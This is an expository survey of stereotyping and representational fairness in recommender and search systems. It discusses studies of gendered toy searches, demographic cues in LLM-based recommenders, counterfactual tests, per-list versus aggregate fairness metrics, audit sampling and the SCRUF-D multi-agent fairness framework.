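The girls in this example are consumers, and the system misrepresents them by treating each one as a typical girl. Designers once did this on purpose. Grundy, an early program that recommended novels, assumed that men liked suspense, tolerated violence and disliked romance, according to *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017). A system can produce similar lists without any such rule. In 2023, Ahn and Lin observed in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* that researchers had still not thoroughly defined stereotyping in recommender systems.

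### Pencil boxes and toys

*Pink for Princesses, Blue for Superheroes* (Raj, Milton and Ekstrand, 2021) is a position paper that presents examples from real websites as screenshots, without counts. In its shopping example, an Amazon search for pencil boxes "for kids" returned a plain top result and plain related recommendations. Searching "for girls" brought up shiny pink boxes with unicorns and rainbows, while "for boys" brought up blue and green ones with superheroes, sea creatures and video games. A parent who ran only one of these searches would probably notice nothing odd. Raj and colleagues also pointed out that the neutral boxes were dull, so a child who wanted an attractive one had to choose from the gendered results.

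The following year, Raj and Ekstrand (2022), in *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess*, counted how often this happened with toys. They used earlier research and campaigns to compile lists of toys that people stereotypically associate with boys, with girls or with neither. The boys' list included microscopes and science project kits. They searched Amazon and Target for each toy "for boys", "for girls" and "for kids". If the "for kids" results shared more products with the girls' results than with the boys', they concluded that the site associated the toy with girls.

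Among the toys with the strongest associations, 97 per cent at Amazon and 72 per cent at Target matched the stereotype in the earlier sources. Target had decided to stop sorting toys by gender, but its search engine still reproduced much of the old division. Shoppers typed the child's gender in these searches, so the results don't show that either shop would recommend different toys to a girl if the shopper hadn't specified gender. Raj and Ekstrand left the study of recommendations to later research.

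### Tastes that few people combine

A shop could produce a similar pattern without knowing any child's gender. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) points out that collaborative filtering infers a person's dislikes, as well as their likes, from people with similar tastes. If most children who like dolls' houses dislike telescopes, the system tends to infer that the next child who likes dolls' houses will dislike telescopes.

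The problem arises because the system usually has only one embedding for each person. Suppose that a telescope is at (1, 0), a dolls' house is at (0, 1), and a jigsaw and a board game are both at (0.7, 0.7). A girl who loves telescopes and dolls' houses equally must be placed between them, say at (0.7, 0.7). The telescope and the dolls' house then score 0.7 for her, but the jigsaw and the board game score 0.98, so a list of two leaves out both of her favourites. Moving her to (1, 0) would put the telescope first but the dolls' house last. Guo and colleagues proved that such a system may be able to recommend every item to somebody, but not be able to recommend certain items together to anyone, whatever their history.

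Guo and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority. Each minority user liked one topic that only the minority liked and one popular with the majority. If the system had followed their true tastes, about 45 per cent of the items in their two-item lists would have come from the minority topic. The actual share was over 99 per cent, and no minority user got one item from each topic. The researchers had deliberately made the minority topic unlike the others, so the figure is not an estimate for any real service. But they found a related pattern in real film ratings. Among 400 popular films, the system could recommend 89 per cent individually, but it recommended only 8 per cent of possible pairs together to any user.

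One can detect this flattening by comparing a list with the reader's own tastes, without looking at anyone else's list. The reader's tastes matter because a list made up entirely of films from a minority culture is a good one for somebody who wants only those films.

### Names, restaurants and films

Recommenders built on language models can also respond to words unrelated to what a person wants. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation*, trained a recommender based on BERT, an early language model, on Yelp reviews from seven North American cities. They gave it requests such as "Can you make a restaurant reservation for Jamal?" and changed only the name. Requests with names associated with Black people produced 69 per cent of the recommendations in the lowest price band, and requests with names associated with white people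 produced 31 per cent. The white-associated names had the larger share in the two highest price bands.

These percentages don't show how many cheap restaurants a typical list contained. The name may have belonged to a friend of the user, in which case the system was stereotyping someone who wasn't using it. In either case, a list of cheap restaurants is a reasonable answer to the request, and the bias is visible only in comparison with the list for someone called Jack.

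Newer models show similar differences. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) gave Google's small Gemma 3 models a catalogue of 500 films and at most one fact about a person, then asked them to pick 20 films for that person. The table shows the average share of action films among the 4-billion-parameter version's picks over five runs.

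| Description of the person | Action films | Number in a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0% | 7.0 |
| A boy | 40.5% | 8.1 |
| A male | 32.0% | 6.4 |
| A girl | 14.8% | 3.0 |
| A female | 18.0% | 3.6 |

This is close to the toy example. Three action films in a list of 20 wouldn't seem odd, but the boy gets eight. Andre and colleagues also found that when they told a larger Gemma model that the person was an action fan, its lists for different groups generally became more alike. This kind of stereotyping may therefore be worst for new users, about whom the system knows little else.

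### The counterfactual test

The counterfactual test asks whether this person's list would have been different if only the group signal had changed. Write L(h, g) for the list that a system produces from a person's history h and a group signal g, such as a recorded gender. The person's list passes if

L(h, g) = L(h, g′)

for every other value g′ of the signal. In the toy shop, we would take one girl, keep everything she has bought or clicked on, and change the recorded gender to male. If four science toys appear, her list fails.

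With this test, a condition again applies to each recommendation opportunity. The girl's list fails no matter how many science toys the shop shows to other girls. But the condition concerns how the system made the list rather than what the list contains, and checking it requires a second list that no customer receives.

With language models it is harder to tell whether a list has passed, because their answers also change when someone merely rewords the request. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B the top 25 films or songs in a real user's history and asked for recommendations. They then repeated the request with one added sentence stating the user's gender, age group or both, for example "The user's profile: gender is female." As a control for rewording, they also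 rephrased the original request in three ways without adding information.

They scored how much each new list differed from the original, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common, giving more weight to the top places. For GPT-5.6 Terra's film lists, the average difference was 0.50 after rewording and 0.57 after adding the sentence about identity. Without the rewording control, one might have attributed the whole 0.57 to gender and age. Across the three models and two datasets, the sentence about identity changed the lists by 0.03 to 0.08 more than rewording did.

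To check the direction of the change, Gan and Dong also scored each item by its popularity within the user's group minus its popularity among all users, on a scale where the most popular item in each set of users had a popularity of 1. Adding the sentence raised the list's average score by 0.055 to 0.068, so women's lists, for instance, moved towards items especially popular with women. The effect was small but appeared with every model and dataset.

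These results are averages over many users, so they don't show which users got a stereotyped list. To judge one person's list, we would have to produce many lists with and without the signal and compare the two sets. Any difference is also hard to interpret without a control for wording. *HALF* (2025) reports that when the request included a demographic cue, the lists from Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, the most stable of eight models tested, had an overlap of about 0.48 to 0.54 with the neutral list. Overlap is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either, so a score of 0.5 means that two lists of 20 share about 13 items. Gan and Dong's results suggest that rewording alone might cause much of this seemingly large change.

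A neutral list can also be a misleading standard. Andre and colleagues found that the largest Gemma model they tested gave 91 per cent Western films to a person with no description, 94 per cent to an American and 22 per cent to a Japanese person. The neutral list may be what the model gives to someone it treats as Western, which would explain why only the Japanese person's list seems to depend on nationality when compared with it. In the table above, the neutral list is likewise much closer to the boy's than to the girl's. It is safer to compare groups with one another as well as with a neutral list.

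### When the group signal is part of the taste

The test works best when the group signal is a separate fact that researchers can change. Suppose a girl's relatives have always given her dolls, so her history is full of them. If the shop changes her recorded gender to male, it will probably still recommend dolls, and her list will pass the test. The shop could change her history too, but somebody would have to decide what she would have owned as a boy. Some of the dolls may reflect what others expected of her and some may be toys she loves, and her history doesn't show which.

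Language models can infer a person's group from such tastes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations in which a user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, many of them stereotypical of some group. They examined three open models' answers and the models' internal representations of the user. When the user hadn't mentioned gender or race, all three models inferred them from the stereotypical items. Some of these inferences persisted even when the user had said otherwise. For example, Gemma 2 treated a user who had said he was a man as a woman after he talked about hobbies such as clothing design. A test that changes only the stated gender would therefore miss part of what affects the answers.

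The way a person writes can carry a similar signal. Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, gave models the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for 20 recommendations in different varieties of English. Compared with requests in Southern American English, Llama 3.1 70B chose on average 5.9 more Indian restaurants when the request mixed Hindi and English, and 3.8 more when it was in Indian English. The larger of two models from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family showed no significant difference. Researchers can still test for this effect by rewriting a request in another dialect, but a company that only changes the ethnicity recorded in its database would not detect it.

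*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this blind spot can be, although it studied providers instead of consumers. Three language models repeatedly chose 10 posts from sets of 100 by Twitter users whose age, gender and other characteristics were known from a survey. Even when the models saw only the text, the share of posts by users aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rejected ones. The models favoured news and social issues, which made up 49 per cent of the oldest group's posts and 15 per cent of the youngest group's. Adding users' demographic details to information such as likes and follower counts changed little. A test that altered only the stated age would therefore have suggested that age hardly mattered, even though older users got more exposure.

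Many services don't know their users' gender or race, so they have no label to change and can't sort lists by group. They could guess from behaviour, but this might hide the people they need to find. A shop that classed children who bought telescopes as boys would count the list of a girl who bought one as evidence about how it treats boys.

A list can also fail the test without being unfair. Andre and colleagues ask whether recommending Italian films to someone who speaks Italian is personalisation or bias. The recommendation seems harmless if the person asked for films in Italian, but less so if the system guessed their nationality from a surname and dropped the Korean films they usually watch. Gender is harder still, because recommending romances to women on the basis that women watch more of them may help sustain that difference.

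The counterfactual test also can't replace a check on the content of each list. A shop that never shows science toys to any child would pass the test, and so would a search engine that returned the pornographic page Noble found to everyone who typed "black girls".

### Three kinds of harm in one interaction

Herlihy and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, define harms for a single interaction instead of a comparison. At time t, user i enters an input xᵢᵗ, such as a query, and the system returns an output yᵢᵗ. Three further symbols describe the user's sensitive attributes, such as gender or race:

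- A is the user's true attributes.
- Ā is the attributes the user has revealed, with blanks for the rest.
- Â is the attributes the system infers or uses, which may be right, wrong or blank.

The table shows their conditions for harm when a user starts the interaction. The last kind is a failure of service, and the others are representational harms.

| Harm | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory output | A harm detector flags y, given A | The system suggests "outfits for chubby women" |
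| Erasure or reification | Â differs from A for some attribute | A search for "bi pride outfit ideas" returns "gay pride flag shirts" |
| Poor quality of service | Â is blank where Ā is not | A search for makeup for darker skin returns results that ignore skin tone |

Derogatory output can be detected from a single list, although the detector may need to know something about the user. Erasure and reification have the same condition, so the notation doesn't distinguish them. Checking that condition requires knowing whether the system's guess about the user is true, but doesn't require another user's list. For example, Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for fashion products for a 25-year-old trader at the investment firm Citadel, and the answer included a men's watch. If the trader is a woman, that list alone shows the mistake. Poor quality of service can also be obvious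 from one list. Otherwise, the simplest check is to repeat the search without the words about skin and see whether the results change.

But if the trader is a man, GPT-4o guessed correctly and the condition for erasure or reification isn't met, even though the guess relied on the same stereotype. The toy shop also meets none of the three conditions. It knows that each girl is a girl, so Â equals A. It hasn't ignored anything she revealed, and dolls are not derogatory. The harm comes from giving a correct attribute too much influence on the list, and finding it requires comparing lists.

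Some of the paper's own examples also show a stereotype only when two outputs are compared. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o for travel tips for "Ali" and for "Michael", it advised Ali to "verify" his documents and tell his bank about the trip to avoid "freezing of your accounts". It advised Michael to "organize" his documents and avoid "access issues". Either set of tips would be sensible for any traveller. In another example, GPT-4o captioned two photographs of groups of women, describing one group as having "diverse skin tones" and the other as elegantly dressed for a celebration. Neither caption is rude, and a reader would have to see both to notice that GPT-4o had mentioned skin colour for only one group.

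## Measuring fairness list by list and in total

A company that produces millions of lists a day can't read them all, so it has to judge them by a few numbers. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that researchers have used over 30 metrics for fairness in recommender systems, and that it is often hard to tell what they measure. The choice of metric matters because two systems can have the same score even if one leaves a group out of some lists entirely.

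### Three ways to score a group

In *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024) gave a recommender three fairness goals at once, each with its own metric and group of items, and tested it on film ratings and lending data.

One metric compares the group's share of all recommendations with a target share. The group's share is the number of times its items appear in a set of lists, divided by the total number of places in those lists. The score is that share divided by the target, capped at 1. For loans in sectors that lenders seldom fund, the target was 20 per cent, so a share of 15 per cent would score 0.75.

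Rank-weighted utility gives more credit for higher places. In the usual version, place r is worth 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place is worth 1, second place 0.63 and tenth place 0.29. Aird and colleagues add up these values for the group and for all other items, then divide each total by the number of items it covers. A group with a tenth as many films as the rest therefore needs only a tenth of their total utility to score the same.

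Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the group's highest-ranked item in each list. A list scores 1 if that item is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and 0 if the group is missing. The metric averages these scores and divides the average by a target, which was 0.5 for loans of more than $5,000.

Like amortized fairness, all three metrics combine results from many lists. Suppose two lending sites each produce 100 lists of ten loans, and a fifth of all places should go to a neglected group. Site P puts loans from this group in second and eighth place in every list. Site Q does the same in 80 lists. In another ten lists, it puts the group's loans in first, eighth, ninth and tenth place, and in the remaining ten it includes none.

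| Measure | Site P | Site Q |
|---|---|---|
| Group's share of all places | 20% | 20% |
| Group's total rank-weighted utility | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lists without the group | 0 | 10 |

None of the three metrics would reveal the ten lists with no loans from the group, and Q scores slightly higher than P on rank-weighted utility. Mean reciprocal rank comes closest to a per-list requirement, because a second or third loan from the group adds nothing to a list's score. But moving the group's top loan from second place to first adds 0.5, which exactly offsets what Q loses when another list has no loan from the group instead of one in second place.

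A small change to the share metric would prevent this. Aird and colleagues cap the score at 1 only after adding up all the lists, when the lists have already offset each other. If they capped each list's score at 1 and then averaged the scores, P would score 1 and Q would score 0.9.

The three metrics may still suit Aird and colleagues' purpose. The researchers were studying fairness to providers, who can often wait for a later list. They chose the metrics to be very different from one another, not to recommend them for any particular service.

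### Behind in every list but ahead in total

Combining lists can even reverse the result. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, compare two ways of checking whether relevant items from two groups, Orange and Blue, get equal exposure. By "user" they mean a single recommendation event, so a person who visits twice counts as two users. For user u,

gap(u) = average exposure of relevant Orange items in u's list − average exposure of relevant Blue items in u's list

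The per-user gap is the average of gap(u) over all users. The aggregate gap ignores who saw what:

aggregate gap = average exposure of relevant Orange items across all lists − average exposure of relevant Blue items across all lists

In their illustration, a social network ranks posts for a frequent user and a casual user. Orange posts rank below Blue posts for both users, yet they are closer to the top overall, with a mean position of 4.3 compared with 4.7 for Blue posts. The following positions would produce these averages.

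| | Orange posts | Blue posts |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 2nd, 3rd | 1st |
| Casual user | 8th | 6th, 7th |
| Mean position | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The reversal happens because the two groups' posts appeal mostly to different users. The network has less data on the casual user, so it ranks the posts this user would like lower. Most of the relevant Blue posts are in the casual user's list, and most of the relevant Orange posts are in the frequent user's. If every relevant post had the average position for its list (2 for the frequent user and 7 for the casual one), Orange would be ahead by 1⅔ places on average. Orange ranks below Blue within each list, which reduces this lead by 1⅓ places, to a third of a place.

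Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. A well-known case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate overall because they tended to apply to departments that admitted a larger share of their applicants. When researchers accounted for department, women had a slight advantage.

Prost and colleagues proved that the aggregate gap depends on the gaps within lists and on two other factors, performance and competition. Performance is how much more exposure the system gives to relevant items than to irrelevant ones. Competition is the number of relevant items in a list. For example, if Orange posts appeal mainly to people with broad interests, they compete with many other relevant posts and get less exposure on average, even if the system treats Orange and Blue posts equally in every list.

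Prost and colleagues then ran 160 simulations in which the recommender had a fixed bias and the other two factors varied. The aggregate gap differed from the true per-user gap by an average of 4.0 percentage points. A real company usually can't calculate the per-user gap directly, because it seldom learns about more than one item that a user would have liked on a given occasion. They therefore estimated it by reweighting the data so that both groups had the same mix of users, which reduced the average error to 0.9 points.

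They also tried this on a working recommender, which they don't name. One group's relevant items had less exposure in aggregate, but more when the researchers compared users with similar characteristics. They didn't publish the amounts because the data were sensitive, so it isn't clear how large the reversal was.

The per-user gap is also an average, so it does not set a requirement for each list. If Orange is two places below Blue in half the lists and two places above it in the other half, the per-user gap is zero. A company could instead count the lists in which gap(u) exceeds some limit. But gap(u) is undefined for a list in which only one group has relevant items, and it measures exposure rather than how the items depict anyone.

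Equal group averages can also hide differences between individuals. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models recommended films to 12 groups defined by gender, age and occupation. It used the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone is equally well served and approaches 1 when very few people get all the benefit. For one model, GLM-4-9B, the index was 0.13 between groups but 0.71 between individuals. The study measured inequality in recommendation quality, but a group's average portrayal could hide differences between lists in the same way.

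### Counting the lists that fail

A per-list metric judges each list before combining the results. The simplest is the share of lists that fall below a threshold:

failure rate = number of lists with s < t / total number of lists

where s is the group's share of a list and t is the lowest acceptable share. For sites P and Q, with t set at one loan in ten, the failure rates are 0 and 10 per cent.

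Pinterest has used a metric of this kind for beauty and fashion images. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) measures the share of requests for which the top k results include every range of skin tones. A list missing even one of the four ranges scores zero, and a list that includes all four gets the same score however many images it has from each.

The reported improvements are relative, and the largest is 650 per cent, on the home page for new users. That means the score rose to 7.5 times its earlier value. Since it can't exceed 100 per cent, at most about 13 per cent of these lists included every skin tone range beforehand. The published figures don't show how many lists still failed afterwards. The metric also skips images in which Pinterest's software finds no skin tone, so a list can pass because of images below tenth place on the page.

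Even a metric that rules out offsetting can make failures look negligible once a company averages it across lists. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes one that LinkedIn uses, called MinSkew. To calculate it for gender, LinkedIn divides each gender's actual share of a list by its desired share, takes the logarithm, and keeps the lower of the two values. One gender can have more than its desired share only if the other has less, so MinSkew is never above zero and a good list can't cancel a bad one.

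In a three-week test in 2018, LinkedIn re-ranked candidates for half of its recruiters. The average MinSkew of the first 100 candidates improved from −0.259 to −0.011, close to the ideal of zero. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 per cent, so about one search in 20 still failed. Many of those failures may have been slight, since a list could fail by being one person short at one position. A company therefore needs to know both how often lists fail and by how much.

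The worst list shows how bad a failure can be, but it is little help in comparing large systems. Even an unbiased lottery sometimes produces a page with no women, so a million searches will almost certainly include one whether or not the search engine is biased.

An average over the worst few lists is more informative. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (Togashi, Oka and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, which is the average loss among the people who fare worst. For lists, the equivalent is the group's average share over, say, the worst 1 per cent, though the choice of percentage determines whether failures show up. If one list in 1,000 has no women and all the others have 30 per cent, the worst 1 per cent averages 27 per cent women, which seems fine, but the worst 0.1 per cent averages zero.

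Measuring too many lists together can hide a rare failure, but the worst lists may be so bad under every system that they can't be used to compare systems. Rampisela and colleagues use the average of the worst quarter of groups, but they avoid this kind of measure for individuals because it may be zero for most models. Even their best film recommender suggested a film that the person later chose for only about 38 per cent of people, so the worst-served quarter scored zero under every model.

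### Minimums at every position

A list of ten can meet a minimum of three women by putting them in the last three places, where someone who looks at only the top four results won't see them. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) reports that in a search for economists on the German job network XING, women made up 27 per cent of the first 40 results but only 10 per cent of the first ten.

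Researchers deal with this by setting minimums for prefixes, the first k places of a list. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) distinguishes a weak rule, which applies only to the prefix of length k, from a stronger rule, which applies to every prefix at least that long. A rule can also set a maximum. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) calls the minimum "minority protection" and the maximum "restricted dominance".

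At every position k, LinkedIn's minimum for the first k places is the desired share multiplied by k, rounded down. Zehlike and colleagues use a statistical test instead. They reject a list if, at any position, the chance that a lottery with the desired share would produce that few members of the group or fewer is 10 per cent or less. The two rules require very different numbers of women when the desired share is 30 per cent.

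| Places from the top | LinkedIn's minimum | Zehlike and colleagues' minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 0 | 0 |
| First 4 | 1 | 0 |
| First 7 | 2 | 1 |
| First 10 | 3 | 1 |

The test is more lenient because it is meant to detect discrimination against candidates, and a fair process will sometimes produce a list with few women. It is less suitable for protecting readers. A page with one woman and nine men could easily arise by chance, but readers see the same imbalance as they would if discrimination had caused it.

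Testing every prefix also creates false alarms. If women are due half the places, Zehlike and colleagues' table requires one woman in the first four, two in the first seven and three in the first nine. A list of ten filled by fair coin tosses would break at least one of these rules about 13 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 10. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by making each test less strict. For a list of 40, they lower the threshold at each position from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, which brings the overall rate back to 10 per cent.

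The correction works within one list, but a company that tested a million fair lists would still reject about 100,000 of them. It therefore can't treat the number of rejected lists as the number of unfair ones.

If a system draws its lists at random, a group may have its desired share on average but not in the list that a user receives. *Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) calls fairness before the draw "ex ante" and fairness in the resulting ranking "ex post". A per-list requirement has to hold ex post.

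### One bad list in a thousand

Suppose that a service gives women 30 per cent of the places in its lists, but a fault removes all the women from one list in 1,000. Their total share falls to

0.999 × 30% = 29.97%

If the service produces ten million lists a day, 10,000 of them have no women, but a change of 0.03 percentage points would be easy to overlook.

Measuring the total share in a sample wouldn't help. In 3,000 lists of ten, chance alone could easily move the share by half a percentage point in either direction, assuming that each place varies independently. That is more than 15 times the change the fault causes.

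Checking the same 3,000 lists one by one is much more effective. If a proportion r of all lists are bad, the chance that n randomly chosen lists include none of them is

(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 0.001 and n = 3,000, the chance of finding no bad list is about 0.05. An audit of this size would therefore find at least one about 95 per cent of the time if the true rate were 0.1 per cent, and more often if it were higher. An auditor who finds none can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of lists checked.

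The service could pass this audit and still produce nearly 10,000 bad lists a day. Auditors would have to check three million lists without finding a bad one to show with the same confidence that fewer than about ten a day were bad, and no sample can show that the rate is zero.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every bad list. If they miss one in five, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent. If they miss none but find one bad list among the 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16 per cent.

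Choosing lists at random from the whole service can also miss a failure confined to one query. Noble's search for "black girls" returned pornography repeatedly, but that query must have been a tiny fraction of all Google searches. Suppose that one search in 10,000 uses a particular phrase and always returns a demeaning page. A random sample of 3,000 searches would have about a 74 per cent chance of including none of these pages, although anyone who typed the phrase would see the problem at once. Auditors should therefore also take separate samples for the names of groups and for other queries where they expect trouble. They may need separate samples of readers too, because a personalised system could send most of its bad lists to the same few people.

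### What a count can't capture

A list can meet its minimum and still be demeaning. A page of ten results for "construction worker" might include three women, all swimsuit models in hard hats. The page as a whole would meet a 30 per cent minimum, and if the models were in fourth, seventh and tenth place, it would also meet LinkedIn's minimum at every position. Replacing one of these pictures with one of a man might improve the results, but the page would then fall below the minimum.

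In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) note that image results can misrepresent a group even when they include enough people from it. They acknowledge this limit for a broad class of numerical rules, including minimums and maximums. Detecting such misrepresentation requires a person to judge what the pictures show, or software that can reliably imitate such judgements.

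Counting also depends on group labels, and software that predicts them makes mistakes. Mehrotra and Vishnoi tried a gender classifier on Google image results for 96 occupations. Of the pictures it gave a 25 to 50 per cent chance of showing a man, human labellers had marked more than 75 per cent as men.

Enforcing fairness with wrong labels can make a ranking less fair than using no fairness rule. In a simulation by Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 40 per cent of minority labels and 10 per cent of majority labels were wrong. Under fairly strict fairness settings, existing methods that used the labels as if they were correct scored 0.68 or less for balance between the groups, where 1 is perfect. A ranking with no fairness rule scored about 0.75.

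Label errors cause more trouble for per-list metrics than for totals. Suppose software correctly identifies the gender of the person in each picture 90 per cent of the time, for women and men alike. If women are in 30 per cent of the pictures, the software will report 34 per cent, since 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 34. A company that knows the error rate can calculate the correct overall percentage from the reported one.

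It can't correct an individual list in this way. On a page of ten men, the software has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of misclassifying at least one of them as a woman, so nearly two-thirds of all-male pages will pass a rule that requires one woman on every page. An automatic count can therefore estimate the total well while missing most of the lists that break a per-list requirement, unless people check at least some of the lists that pass.

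## Building the requirement into a recommender

A company can use metrics to find bad lists only after people have seen them. To prevent them, it has to change how its recommender makes lists. It can add fairness goals to the ranking, set a minimum for each page, search more widely for candidates, or remove some items.

### Fairness agents that take turns

SCRUF-D (Social Choice for Recommendation Under Fairness – Dynamic), which Burke and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a framework for pursuing several fairness goals at once. Social choice is the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision, as elections do. The framework represents each goal with an "agent", a small program with three functions. The first scores the fairness of recent lists from 0 to 1. The second estimates the person's compatibility with the agent, which is how likely they are to welcome the items it promotes.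 The third gives every item a preference score.

When a user arrives, the system uses the fairness and compatibility scores to choose which agents take part. It combines the agents' preferences with the recommender's predicted ratings and shows the items with the highest totals. It then adds the list to the history used to calculate the next fairness scores.

Aird and colleagues illustrate this process with an invented Kiva example of six loans and lists of three. The Africa agent's goal is an African loan in every list, and the Large agent's is a loan over $5,000 in every list. The Health and Gender agents compare past lists as a whole with the loans in the database. For each lender, a lottery picks one agent, which gives 1 to every loan it promotes and 0 to the rest. The predicted ratings are weighted 0.75 and the agent's scores 0.25. The table shows the results for the first two lenders,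 who have similar tastes.

| Loan | Predicted rating | Total with Health agent | Total with Africa agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, Middle East | 0.6 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Clothing, Central America (large) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Health, Central America | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| Clothing, Middle East (another borrower) | 0.3 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| Farming, Africa (large) | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Health, Africa | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

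The first lender has supported only small loans in Central America and the Middle East, so the Africa and Large agents have little chance in the lottery, and the Health agent wins. The Central American health loan rises to first place, above the lender's two favourites, and the list has no African loan.

The Africa agent's fairness score is now only 0.25, which gives it a high chance in the lottery for the second lender, and it wins. Each African loan has a total score of 0.25, just above the lender's next choices at 0.225. A random tie-break puts the farming loan in third place.

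When the third lender arrives, all four agents have a score of 1 over the evaluation window, the recent lists used for scoring. So no agent takes part, and the lender gets the recommender's list unchanged. If this lender's tastes are like the other two's, that list has no African loan either.

The Africa agent's score of 1 is hard to explain at this point, since only one of the two lists so far had an African loan. The score would be 1 if the window covered only the second list, but the Health agent's score would then be 0, because that list had no health loan. Aird and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and the problem doesn't depend on them. Whenever every list in the window has an African loan, the agent drops out, so the next list can have none, and the agent then corrects for this in somebody else's list.

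### Burke's remark

Both papers mention representational fairness and cite Noble's book. They add that, for their purposes, a system can in practice treat such concerns "in the same way as provider-side fairness". Robin Burke co-wrote both papers and the monograph by Ekstrand and colleagues, which suggests that information subjects may need a requirement on each list.

The two positions are partly compatible. The remark is limited to the purposes of a general framework, and an agent in SCRUF-D may score history by any rule, including one that looks at the worst list. But the system still allows offsetting, because it can leave the next list uncorrected when past lists have scored well. That may be reasonable for a borrower who needs enough lenders in total to see a loan. It doesn't help the third lender in the example, if what matters is the picture of the world that this lender gets. The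 later experiments don't test the remark, since Aird and colleagues studied only fairness to groups of providers.

### What an agent for every list would need

Turning the Africa agent's goal into a per-list requirement would take three changes. The agent would have to take part every time, get no credit for past lists, and have preferences over whole lists instead of single loans.

Constant participation is easy to arrange, since SCRUF-D already treats the recommender as an agent that always takes part, but it would rule out some ways of choosing agents. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (Aird, All and colleagues, 2023) compares three. The first always picks the agent with the lowest fairness score, which can keep the others from being chosen if that score improves slowly. The second, a lottery, avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee that a given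 agent will act. The third includes all the agents and varies their weights, so only this method could accommodate an agent with a permanent place.

The system would also have to stop favouring the agents most compatible with each user. In the lottery, an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its unfairness (1 minus its fairness score) multiplied by the square of the user's compatibility with it. If two agents are equally unfair and a lender's compatibility is 0.8 with one and 0.2 with the other, the odds are 0.64 to 0.04, so the less compatible agent wins only about 6 per cent of the time. This keeps recommendations accurate, but a lender who has never considered Africa will seldom see an African loan. Burke and colleagues call users with such narrow majority tastes "bossy", because they get fully personalised lists while more tolerant users give up some personalisation for the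 sake of fairness. If the aim is to prevent users from getting a one-sided picture, the "bossy" users may be the ones who most need a different list.

Even an agent that always acts can fail to meet its goal. If the second lender's third choice had a predicted rating of 0.4 instead of 0.3, its total would be 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, and neither African loan would make the list. Raising the agent's weight to 0.5 would fix this, but both African loans would then total 0.5, ahead of 0.3 for the lender's favourite, and take the top two places when the goal requires only one.

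The agent can't represent the rule that one African loan is enough, because it scores each loan separately. Burke and colleagues' framework assumes preferences over single items, and Aird and colleagues say in a footnote that they plan to consider preferences over entire lists in future work. An agent that scored whole lists could give 1 to any list with an African loan and 0 to any other. If the system then chose the highest-rated list among those scoring 1, the second lender would get their two favourites and an African loan. The list's predicted ratings would total 1.1 instead of 1.4, a drop of about 21 per cent.

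Aggregate goals reduce accuracy less than per-list rules because the system can meet them on the lists where doing so affects accuracy least. In Aird and colleagues' tests on real Kiva data, the best way of combining scores brought their overall fairness measure above 0.9 out of 1 without a noticeable loss of accuracy. A per-list rule has to apply to every lender, including those with no interest in loans to Africa.

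Applying the requirement to each list does have one practical advantage. Some systems try to be fair by preparing a balanced set of lists for all their users in advance. Aird, All and colleagues point out that only a few of those users may arrive in a given period, so the lists people see may not be balanced. If every prepared list meets the requirement by itself, the lists people see will meet it whichever users arrive.

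Newer designs still let a system skip checks on a list because earlier lists did well. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework in which language models represent users, providers and third parties such as local communities. To save computation, the system may skip an agent if recent lists have consistently met its objectives. But the framework also lets a company run chosen agents on every query, as a per-list requirement would need.

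### Re-ranking one page

A simpler approach is to leave the scores alone and set a minimum for the finished page. Suppose a search for "CEO" must show at least three women among ten pictures. The system can proceed as follows:

1. Sort all the candidate pictures by relevance score.
2. Reserve places for the three highest-scoring pictures of women.
3. Fill the other seven places with the highest-scoring pictures that remain, whoever they show.
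4. Sort the ten chosen pictures by score.

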